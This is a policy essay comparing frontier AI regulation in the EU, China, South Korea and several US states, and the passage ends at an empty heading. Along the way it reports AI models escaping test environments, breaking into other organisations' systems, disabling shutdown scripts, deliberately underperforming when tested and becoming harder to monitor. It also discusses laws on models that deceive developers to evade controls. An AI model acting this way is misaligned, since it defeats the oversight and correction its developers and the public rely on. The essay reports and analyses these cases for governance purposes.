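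The sixteen-month delay also has a lasting effect, because it gives companies more time to put systems on the market before the high-risk duties begin. Those systems will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 can therefore stay outside the duties for years, as can further copies of the same version. Software usually changes, so some private systems will eventually come under the duties. High-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

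The official explanation for the delay is that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow under the high-risk rules, such as those on how to test training data, were not ready. Some governments had also not set up the national authorities that would supervise companies. The European Union concluded that keeping the original date would have raised costs too much.

This explanation is credible because it also accounts for the difference between the layers. The frontier layer had one regulator in Brussels and a Code that experts wrote in nine months, and the drafters expected it to cover between five and fifteen companies. It didn't need technical standards or twenty-seven national authorities. The high-risk layer has to reach the makers of surgical tools, exam software and credit scores, as well as many of the organisations that use them, so it would have been harder to launch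 even if no one in Brussels had discussed loss of control.

The amendments also included changes that missing standards do not explain. Lawmakers softened the duty to train staff in AI, simplified the registration of some systems, extended concessions for small firms to somewhat larger ones, and moved most rules for AI in machinery to a separate law. The regulation cites consultations with stakeholders and a heavier compliance burden than expected, so pressure from industry to cut costs probably played a part. That pressure need not be related to catastrophic risk, since a company that sells credit-scoring software wants a later deadline whatever the EU does about frontier models.

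Crowding out is plausible, but it could explain only part of the delay to the high-risk rules. In 2025 the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on which systems count as high-risk and how their makers should comply, and the Code for general-purpose models came out in July of that year. If skilled officials worked on the Code when they would otherwise have worked on the guidelines, the frontier layer did slow the high-risk rules, though this is hard to show from the public record. More officials in the AI Office would not have finished the work of the standards bodies or persuaded national governments to appoint regulators.

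The new ban counts against the claim. The same amendments that postponed the rules on hiring also prohibited "nudification" apps and AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, with less than five months between adoption and application. Lawmakers dealt quickly with a serious present harm while Europe was preparing to enforce its frontier rules. The ban needed no technical standard, and few companies would defend such products in public. Lawmakers also let more organisations process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to find and correct bias.

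Late standards and a campaign to reduce costs therefore explain the delay better than attention to catastrophe does. Even so, a nested regime was supposed to protect both concerns, and for now its two layers are far apart in implementation. Putting both in one law did not make them equally easy to carry out. Reopening the Act to fix one layer also let lawmakers loosen other parts of it.

Some work on the delayed layer continues. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments until January 2027 on a template for assessing a system's effects on fundamental rights. The duty to use it begins in December 2027. Rights groups also still have a place in the process, even though the rules they care most about are late. In November 2026, a deputy director of the Center for Democracy and Technology's European branch, which had criticised the third draft, became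 a co-chair of the Act's advisory forum.

### What the AI Office has done so far

The frontier layer is in force, but the AI Office has few staff to enforce it. A Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that the office had 145 people in six teams, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports 36 people in the evaluation unit.

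The Code's chairs had asked for 100 people in the safety unit and 200 working on the Act altogether, along with higher pay and faster hiring, so that the EU could compete for experts with Britain's AI Security Institute. The Commission has proposed 38 new posts. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026) describes them as an expansion already under way, but Soares reports that they still depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Even if every new post went to the safety unit, it would have 76 people, 24 fewer than the chairs wanted.

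The amendments also made the AI Office responsible for supervising many AI systems whose maker built the underlying model, as well as AI inside very large platforms and search engines. The office is therefore partly responsible for enforcing the rules on chatbot labels and some banned practices. This work could in future crowd out frontier oversight, because an office with limited staff has to choose between investigating a frontier model that may help hackers and a popular app that manipulates its users. The law now provides for adequate resources, but only within the ordinary budget procedure.

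The Commission first used its formal powers in the week of 24 August 2026. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, it asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect those models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the security questions had not gone to every provider, because the Commission was already in close contact with some. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, and ignoring that one can lead to a fine.

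Theft is a sensible place to start, since other safeguards matter much less once someone has stolen the weights. But as reported, neither set of questions covered discrimination or any other risk to fundamental rights except the copyright of authors and artists. The first few months of a new regime are a small sample, but the same pattern over several years would support the critics' view that a duty to look for risks to rights means little unless someone checks.

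In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had reached the internet and broken into other organisations' systems. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases the EU could restrict, withdraw or even recall models. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned recalls in connection with particular incidents. By then, the EU's cybersecurity agency had gained access to a leading model from each company and was testing both.

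In October the Commission demanded information from the two companies (dpa-AFX, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). By late November, according to Uuk, it had asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who would confirm only that officials were assessing the replies.

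The Act may not cover the incidents, because they took place during testing and the Act exempts research. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question in October, and Stanciuc reports that legal experts doubted whether the law applied. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

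The Code partly supports the Commission's side. Its signatories, who include both companies, accept that they should assess and reduce systemic risk throughout a model's life, including development before release. But a voluntary code can't extend the law it rests on. If the exemption applies, the Act has a serious gap, because a model can escape its developers' control before anyone puts it on the market. Waiting until release to regulate makes more sense for a hiring tool, which can't reject applicants until an employer uses it.

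By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced a fine, a recall or a formal proceeding under these powers. Its compliance dialogues may have changed what developers do, but they are private, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company added a safeguard because of the Act or would have added it anyway. Incident reporting is the clearest addition so far. The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed a report on one of its incidents. Regnier would not say when the report had arrived, although the law requires providers to report without undue delay.

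In an open letter to EU leaders, several nonprofits, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell called for the Commission to use all its powers. They also warned that the most demanding duties depend on what providers report about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which helped organise an earlier appeal, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She may be right, but an early fine would set a bad tone if a court overturned it under the research exemption.

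### Whether to raise the threshold

The small staff is one reason many people want the Commission to change the compute threshold. The Code's chairs warned in July 2025 that the 10^25 threshold might soon no longer identify the most advanced models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to pass it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

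The July amendments did not change the number, and they preserved the Commission's power to change it without a new law. The procedure is not much of an obstacle. The Commission would adopt a delegated act, and the European Parliament and the national governments would have three months to object, or six if either asked for an extension.

Part of the case for a higher threshold is staffing. With ten providers, a safety team of 38 has almost four people for each. If 200 models were above the threshold, which is roughly the middle of GovAI's forecast for the end of 2028, each person would have about five to follow.

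A higher threshold would also leave out some efficiently trained models that deserve attention, and the Commission would have to designate those one by one. Frequent changes also make planning harder, because a company that plans a training run a year ahead needs to know which rules will apply when it finishes.

The chairs also suggested that providers get a quick and reliable way to rebut the presumption, and that the Commission explore thresholds based on capabilities. A good rebuttal procedure would let the makers of harmless models leave the regime early. It would take staff time, but less than supervising those models for years. Touzet's simpler proposal is that the AI Office concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. This needs no legal change, but smaller companies would still have legal duties and could not be sure that the regulator would keep ignoring them.

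The chairs also asked the Commission to declare that the duties apply only to risks specific to frontier capabilities. This would spare developers from testing for dangers that older models already pose and help a small team set priorities. It would also give providers an official reason to leave most discrimination out of their assessments, at least a year before the Act's rules on hiring software begin to apply.

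## General frameworks that name extreme risks: China and South Korea

China and South Korea both address extreme risk in documents that cover AI in general. China's framework describes the dangers in detail but is not binding. South Korea's law does place a duty on developers of very large models, who must work out for themselves what the dangers are.

### China's three classes of risk

TC260 is a Chinese standards committee that works under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. It published its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* in September 2024 and has issued a new version every September since.

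The latest, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), sorts risks by their source. Inherent risks, also translated as "endogenous", come from the technology itself and include false answers, biased algorithms and poisoned training data. Application risks come from how the technology is used. For example, an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) may exceed its permissions, or a criminal may automate cyberattacks. Derivative risks are effects on society, culture and the environment, up to and including AI that escapes human control.

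Loss of control therefore falls into all three classes. A model that deceives its testers or takes system permissions without authorisation is an inherent risk. An agent that has a legitimate task but starts a cyberattack on its own is an application risk. A lasting escape from human control is a derivative risk.

| Version | What it adds on loss of control | Other main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | AI might one day gain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power | The first list of inherent and application risks |
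| 2.0 (2025) | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first; preventing loss of control becomes a principle | Derivative risks and a system for grading risks |
| 3.0 (2026) | Misbehaviour that testers have already seen in models | Risks from agents and robots |

The wording of the first two versions comes from The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In 2024, TC260 wrote only that such a future could not be ruled out. By 2026, it cited industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, deliberately underperformed after noticing they were being tested, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. It also warned that models had begun to improve themselves, and that humans might become unable to control the speed and direction of progress.

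TC260's general framework has treated an extreme risk more fully with each revision, while NIST's Core still dates from 2023. This counts against the simplest version of the dilution claim. But TC260's list ranges from chatbots that state false facts about a person to foreign export controls that cut off China's supply of chips, and a company has to decide which risks to address first.

SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European standards office in China, describes the grading principles introduced in version 2.0. The framework grades systems on five levels according to where they are used, how intelligent they are and how widely people use them. The first and third factors suit present harms better than catastrophic ones. A specialised biology model with a few hundred users in research laboratories would score low on scale, although it might be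 more dangerous than a chatbot with millions of users.

### The novice with a chatbot, in Chinese guidance

In version 1.0 of its framework, TC260 already warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, make, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found a deeper discussion of catastrophic risks in version 2.0, where TC260 warned of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of such weapons and of missiles.

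In version 1.0, TC260 gave two technical measures for this risk. Developers should keep sensitive material about these weapons out of their training data and get better at tracing what people ultimately use their systems for. Both measures are sensible, but neither requires anyone to test whether the finished model can help a novice, and neither sets a level of ability at which a developer should stop. Filtering also has limits, because a model that knows a lot of ordinary biology may work out some of what the filter removed.

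Version 3.0 is clearer about who should act. According to *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on China National Radio's website (央广网), the government is to improve rules, standards and monitoring, and companies are to build safety into every stage from design to withdrawal. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped to draft the framework, described three layers of checking, in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the internet regulator, said in the same report that regular professional testing of models' safety guardrails was still missing, which, if true, leaves third parties little to verify.

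None of this is compulsory. Wen Yuheng, a scholar of AI law, explains in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that version 3.0 is a benchmark regulators may follow when supervising products. That may give it more force than NIST's framework has in the United States, since a Chinese company has good reason to follow the stated preferences of the regulator that registers its models. But version 3.0 contains little on weapons that is specific enough for a regulator to check.

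China's binding AI rules concern harms other than extreme risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes them. Since August 2023, providers of public-facing generative AI that can shape public opinion or mobilise people have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. They must show, among other things, that the model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and respects individual rights. A recommended national standard from April 2025 turns these goals into tests across 31 categories of risk, including discrimination, commercial fairness and reliability.

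China already requires developers to undergo a check before release, which American advocates of frontier rules have wanted for years. But the requirement is triggered by influence over the public, and the assessment mainly covers content and ordinary security. A developer could pass it without testing whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding evaluations of catastrophic risk to the existing system, which would be a much smaller step than creating a new regulator.

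Binding rules for present harms came first, and there is little sign that later attention to loss of control has slowed them. The detailed standard on content and discrimination appeared between versions 1.0 and 2.0 of the framework. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that the regulator has become more cautious about binding law since its generative AI rules, and works through TC260's yearly updates instead. That caution affects rules for both present harms and loss of control. A Chinese foreign ministry official said in August 2026 that work on broader AI legislation was speeding up, according to The Straits Times.

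The rules on agents come closest to a duty to address loss of control. In guidelines issued in May 2026, the regulator and other agencies told developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and gave users the final say over an agent's decisions. This is more specific than a principle, but developers can meet a duty to improve by making only a small improvement.

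### Thresholds and emergencies

Zhang and colleagues, who wrote before version 3.0 came out, find that the largest gap is in preparation for emergencies. China does treat such emergencies as serious in its official documents. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, TC260 issued guidelines for generative AI incidents, with ten categories of incident, four levels of severity and four phases of response: prevention, early warning, rescue and recovery.

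The first two phases, prevention and early warning, are the weak ones for AI. Officials know which buildings to reinforce against an earthquake and what their instruments should measure, but they lack comparable knowledge for dangerous models. Zhang and colleagues propose filling this gap with compulsory frontier safety policies, in which capability thresholds and planned safeguards would serve as prevention and repeated tests as early warning. The proposal fits China's system well, but the ratings of Western policies suggest that a developer can publish such a policy and still leave out the audits and risk tolerances that would make it useful.

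Many other countries also lack these procedures. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report by a mostly Chinese group of experts and companies, examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

There is also some direct evidence of dilution. The newsletter AI Safety in China describes a safety report from a major state-affiliated think tank that acknowledged the risk of losing control of highly general AI but ranked it as a medium-to-low governance priority because it was unlikely in the near term. Barrett and colleagues feared this kind of ranking by likelihood. The World Internet Conference group avoids it by sorting risks by whether the damage could be undone. For irreversible damage, the group wants dangerous-capability tests before deployment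 and thresholds set in advance.

### The frameworks that supply the thresholds

Chinese organisations outside government have written such thresholds. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework for developers to adopt. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes. Developers are expected to add safeguards and oversight when a model approaches a yellow line, and a model that crosses a red line may face limits on release or further development. One red line covers lowering the barriers to obtaining and spreading harmful biological agents, and the framework names test sets for measuring a model's knowledge of the subject. These provide the trigger and the test for misuse by novices that TC260 left out.

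That framework, like most company safety policies, assumes that developers keep control of their models, but many leading Chinese developers publish their weights. In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.AI, a developer that releases open-weight models, wrote a companion for such developers, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The two organizations go through the same six stages, from identifying risks to governance, and look for every step that relies on restricting access, monitoring use or withdrawing a model. None of those steps works once the weights are public, and TC260's advice to trace a system's final use fails for the same reason.

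Tse and colleagues keep the red and yellow lines but want developers to set their pre-release triggers more cautiously. The earlier calculation with 20 would-be attackers shows how much more cautiously. There, strong safeguards made a 1-in-1,000 chance per attacker tolerable. If attackers can strip the safeguards from an open model, meeting the same tolerance of 1 in 10,000 a year means that the chance per attacker has to be no more than:

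1/10,000 ÷ 20 = 1/200,000

The open model would have to be 200 times less helpful to an attacker. That figure somewhat overstates the difference, because the largest open models take a lot of computing power and skill to run and modify. Tse and colleagues expect the danger at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced groups. If only two of the 20 could run the model, the limit would be 1 in 20,000.

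Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse, though they say they will add it if new evidence supports doing so. This is the least convincing part of the framework. They acknowledge that nobody can reverse an open release, so a developer could not withdraw an open model that evaded control. The concern is no longer hypothetical, since in August 2026 Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

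Supporters of dedicated rules can argue that these documents show the general framework has failed. After three versions, the best-known Chinese thresholds for biological misuse come from a laboratory and a social enterprise, and no regulator requires developers to use them. In the United States, too, the Berkeley group had to write the detail that NIST had left out. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. Zhang and colleagues note that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills without publishing the results.

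On the other reading, TC260's framework puts a risk on the official agenda, and specialists then work out the tests. Some evidence supports this. TC260's own draft plan for AI safety standards builds on the framework, and Tse and colleagues cite the committee's advice on open-source developers. There is also some overlap in the people involved. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai laboratory, wrote a commentary on version 2.0 for the regulator's website, China Daily reported. But the frontier frameworks also draw heavily on international work and might have been written without TC260.

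The parent-document reading would be much stronger if higher-level rules ever adopted the detail. TC260 could put a yellow line into a national standard, and the regulator could add it to the security assessment. In version 3.0, the committee still says it is "actively studying" common rules for catastrophic risk, which suggests it does not think such rules exist yet.

### South Korea's duty above a threshold

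South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, both promotes and regulates the AI industry. Like the EU's AI Act, it has one set of duties for sensitive uses and another for very large models.

The first set covers "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, energy, hiring and lending. Companies must have a risk management plan, explain results as far as technically possible, protect users and ensure that people can supervise the system. The second set, in Article 32, applies to systems whose total training compute reaches a level set by decree. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, maintain a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry.

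The enforcement decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. It adds conditions on how advanced a system is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety and rights. When the Act took effect, the ministry said that no model, Korean or foreign, yet met the criteria, so the duty initially applied to nobody. Epoch AI had already estimated that at least three models were above 10^26, so either the ministry was not relying on such estimates or the extra conditions excluded those models. More models have probably passed the threshold since, but they are covered only if they also meet the other conditions.

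The penalties are small. A developer that neglects Article 32 can be fined only if it then ignores a ministry order to comply, and the fine is at most 30 million won, roughly $20,000. That is less than a thousandth of the cost of a training run large enough for the article to apply, whereas the EU can fine a provider €15 million or more. The ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines. A large developer would probably comply to protect its reputation and its relations with the government, but the fine gives it almost no additional reason to.

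South Korea's grace period applies to both hiring software and giant models, so protection against the harms from either is weak for now. Unlike the EU's revised timetable, it does not prioritise protection against one kind of harm over the other.

The experience of China and South Korea suggests that naming an extreme risk and imposing a duty on developers are separate steps. China has named weapons and loss of control as risks since 2024 but does not yet require developers to test for them. South Korea's Article 32 requires developers to identify risks but does not specify either of these. A company could therefore submit a careful assessment of privacy, bias and outages that omits misuse by a novice with a chatbot, just as it could under NIST's framework. A ministry official could ask for more but would have no text to cite. China has that text, and its regulator already reviews models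 before release, so it could require a test for biological misuse by adding one item to that review.

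## Separate frontier laws in the United States

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that apply only to frontier developers and deal only with catastrophic risk. They name specific dangers, as China's framework does, and bind developers, as South Korea's Article 32 does. All three are milder than a California bill that failed in 2024, and much of the argument since has been about the duties the later laws left out.

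### SB 1047 and the duty of care

California state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol precise enough for an outsider to check. A "full shutdown" meant stopping the training run and every copy under the developer's control. This excluded copies that others had downloaded, so the shutdown requirement would have offered little protection once a developer had published the weights.

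Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", keep records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it for anything except training and testing. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

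Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from crimes that a model committed with little human supervision. Other harms of comparable severity also counted. The bill did not define "mass casualties".

Courts normally apply the standard of reasonable care after someone has been hurt, but SB 1047 would also have let California's attorney general sue over an imminent threat to public safety. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered how good its safety protocol was, whether it had followed the protocol, and how it compared with its competitors on both. This standard is vague, and a comparison with competitors means little if all of them are careless. But a developer could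 not have complied with the bill just by following a weak policy of its own.

For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the compute used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. If that compute cost $500 million, the maximum penalties would have been $50 million for the first violation and $150 million for each later one.

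Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for important decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

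These objections conflict, since the concern about small models implies that the bill should have covered more models, while the complaint about basic functions is that it covered too much. The concern about small models has held up well, given how many capable models now fall below compute thresholds. The complaint about basic functions is weaker, because the bill's duties concerned critical harms, and a shop that used a large model to answer customers' questions would have had no duties under it. As for the developer, its model could help with a weapon even if most customers used it for routine tasks.

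Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he thought a state law might be justified if Congress did nothing. He wanted rules better grounded in evidence and then asked for an expert report, which Bommasani and colleagues published in 2025.

### SB 53 and the duty to publish

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed another bill by Wiener, SB 53. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, still took no account of sensitive uses, and reserved most duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If scope had been Newsom's main objection to SB 1047, he should have found SB 53 harder to sign. The bills differed mainly in what they required developers to do.

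Large developers must now publish a "frontier AI framework", a legally required version of the frontier safety policy. The framework has to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of a database of AI laws. These include capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, the security of model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. SB 53 sets no level of safety for any of them. For example, a developer could meet the requirement on outside assessments by writing that it hires outside testers when it sees a need.

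A large developer that breaks its own published framework violates state law, which was not true of the voluntary policies. But it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Making the commitments enforceable also gives developers a reason to make fewer ambitious ones.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outsiders took part. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. This second duty covers dangers that release rules do not, such as a model sabotaging research inside the laboratory. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except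 those made reasonably and in good faith.

Employees can report dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or managers. If a worker shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. However, the law protects only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 1047 would have protected all employees, as well as contractors who worked on critical harms.

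SB 53's fines are small. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is less than one day's revenue for even the smallest company that counts as a large developer, and far below the EU's maximum fine. The civil penalty also applies only to large developers. A start-up that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model must report incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

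Legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies might also pose catastrophic risks one day and that further legislation might then be necessary. They also noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. By the test set out at the start, this counts against SB 53, because a large part of it put existing practice into law. The incident reports, the whistleblower rules and the power to enforce a company's promises were new.

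### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a set of negotiated amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) by the law firm Wiley. The amendments replaced almost all of the original text. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version does not require outside audits or include whistleblower protections, and that it sets lower fines than first proposed.

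The remaining provisions of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follow California's law, but New York's regulator is better equipped. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will administer the act. Large developers must file a statement of who owns and runs them before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and they pay the office's costs. The office can write rules and add reporting requirements, while California's emergency office has no comparable power to expand what developers must disclose. New York also gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

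Illinois restored the audit requirement in SB 315. The state Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues call it the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers (*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer may insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, where it has fallen short, and whether the managers in charge of safety have real authority.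 Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary.

This goes beyond what most companies had promised in their own policies. But the Illinois law, like California's, mostly requires a developer to publish a framework and follow it, so a developer with a lenient framework can pass the audit. An audit under SB 1047 would have covered much more, because developers' duties would have included taking reasonable care and not releasing a model with unreasonable risk.

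Secondary sources differ on some of these provisions. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, for example, gives the RAISE Act a start date of 1 July 2027 and lists audits among its duties, but the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and does not require audits. The table follows the bill texts, except for SB 53's start date.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
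|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Who has the main duties | Every developer of a covered model | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Catastrophe | Mass casualties or, for some causes, $500 million in damage | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Same as California | Same as California |
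| Main duties | Shutdown capability, reasonable care, no release at unreasonable risk | Published framework, risk summaries, whistleblower protection | Published framework, risk summaries, ownership statement | Published framework, risk summaries, ownership statement, whistleblower protection |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Yearly | None | None | Yearly |
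| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start date | None | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |

All three enacted laws require developers to report an incident to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

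From January 2027, a large developer that releases a new model in Illinois must summarise the assessments it made under its framework, but Illinois will not require a framework until a year later. In practice, the developer will already have written one for California.

### Sixty deaths and 100,000 lost benefits

The three laws share one definition of catastrophic risk, almost word for word. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must have done one of three things:

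- It gave expert-level help with the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

- Without meaningful human supervision, it carried out a cyberattack, or did something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it.

- It evaded the control of its developer or user.

Suppose a frontier model gives a man expert-level help with a nerve agent, and he uses it to kill 60 people in a train station. This would fall under SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk because of the number of deaths, the type of weapon and the fact that the deaths came from a single incident. A large developer should already have had a framework for assessing such a risk and published a summary of the results. It then has 15 days to report the incident.

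The developer could dispute the case on two grounds. First, the definition excludes information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form, so the developer could argue that a textbook contains the same instructions. That argument should fail if the model assembled the method from fifty scattered papers and corrected the man's mistakes. Second, the developer could claim that the help was not at expert level. This matters because the novice with a chatbot may need only patient, competent guidance of the kind a good student could give.

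Even if the developer loses both arguments, the deaths themselves do not violate SB 53. The developer owes no fine if it followed its framework, reported on time and told the truth. The families would have to sue for negligence, and it would be difficult to prove that the developer was responsible for a criminal's act.

Now suppose a state agency uses the same model to decide who receives benefits, and it wrongly rejects 100,000 people. If each of them loses $1,000 a month for a year, the total is $1.2 billion, more than the property threshold. SB 53 still would not apply, because a mistaken rejection is not a weapon, a crime or an escape from control. It also would not apply if the benefit were medical care and 60 people died without it, or if 60 people each died after following the same bad medical advice from a chatbot.

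Other laws protect the people who lost benefits. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it cuts off a person's welfare payments. Federal law also entitles people to a hearing if a state denies them Medicaid or food stamps, and civil rights law would apply if the model treated applicants differently because of race. In 2024, Colorado passed an AI law aimed at decisions like these.

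These protections mostly bind the agency, and most of them work only if the affected person objects. Someone who has just lost an income must understand the letter, meet the deadline and persuade an official that the software was wrong. SB 53 requires developers to look for weapons risks before anyone is hurt, but neither it nor the right to a hearing requires anyone to test the benefits model in advance. A general framework with binding duties could have required tests for both dangers.

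### Filings and incidents so far

The public record under SB 53 consists mainly of documents such as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. Incident reports, summaries of internal risks and employees' complaints are exempt from California's public records act. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on incidents that combines the details and omits the companies' names. The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force.

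The break-in at Hugging Face by one of OpenAI's unreleased models shows how few events SB 53 may make reportable. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two involve death or bodily injury, after either a loss of control or unauthorised access to a model's weights. Another requires that a catastrophic risk has caused harm. Nothing reported about the break-in suggests an injury or damage near $1 billion.

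That leaves the fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it. Whether the break-in qualifies depends on what the model concealed and what the test was for, so OpenAI might well have had no duty to report it to California.

SB 1047 would have covered more incidents. It would have given developers 72 hours to report any incident in which a covered model acted on its own, rather than at a user's request, and demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm by doing so. A break-in at another company would probably have qualified if the model was large enough to be covered. OpenAI filed a report in the EU on one of its incidents, so at least one frontier law has produced information that a narrower American definition might not have.

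SB 53 largely limits reportable incidents to those involving death, injury or enormous damage, but near misses are most useful to know about before anyone has died. California currently encourages reports about models below the frontier threshold but has no similar provision for near misses. It could ask for brief reports of unauthorised actions outside a test environment, without requiring a full investigation each time. A definition that covered every odd laboratory result would overwhelm officials with reports.

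### Too weak and too narrow

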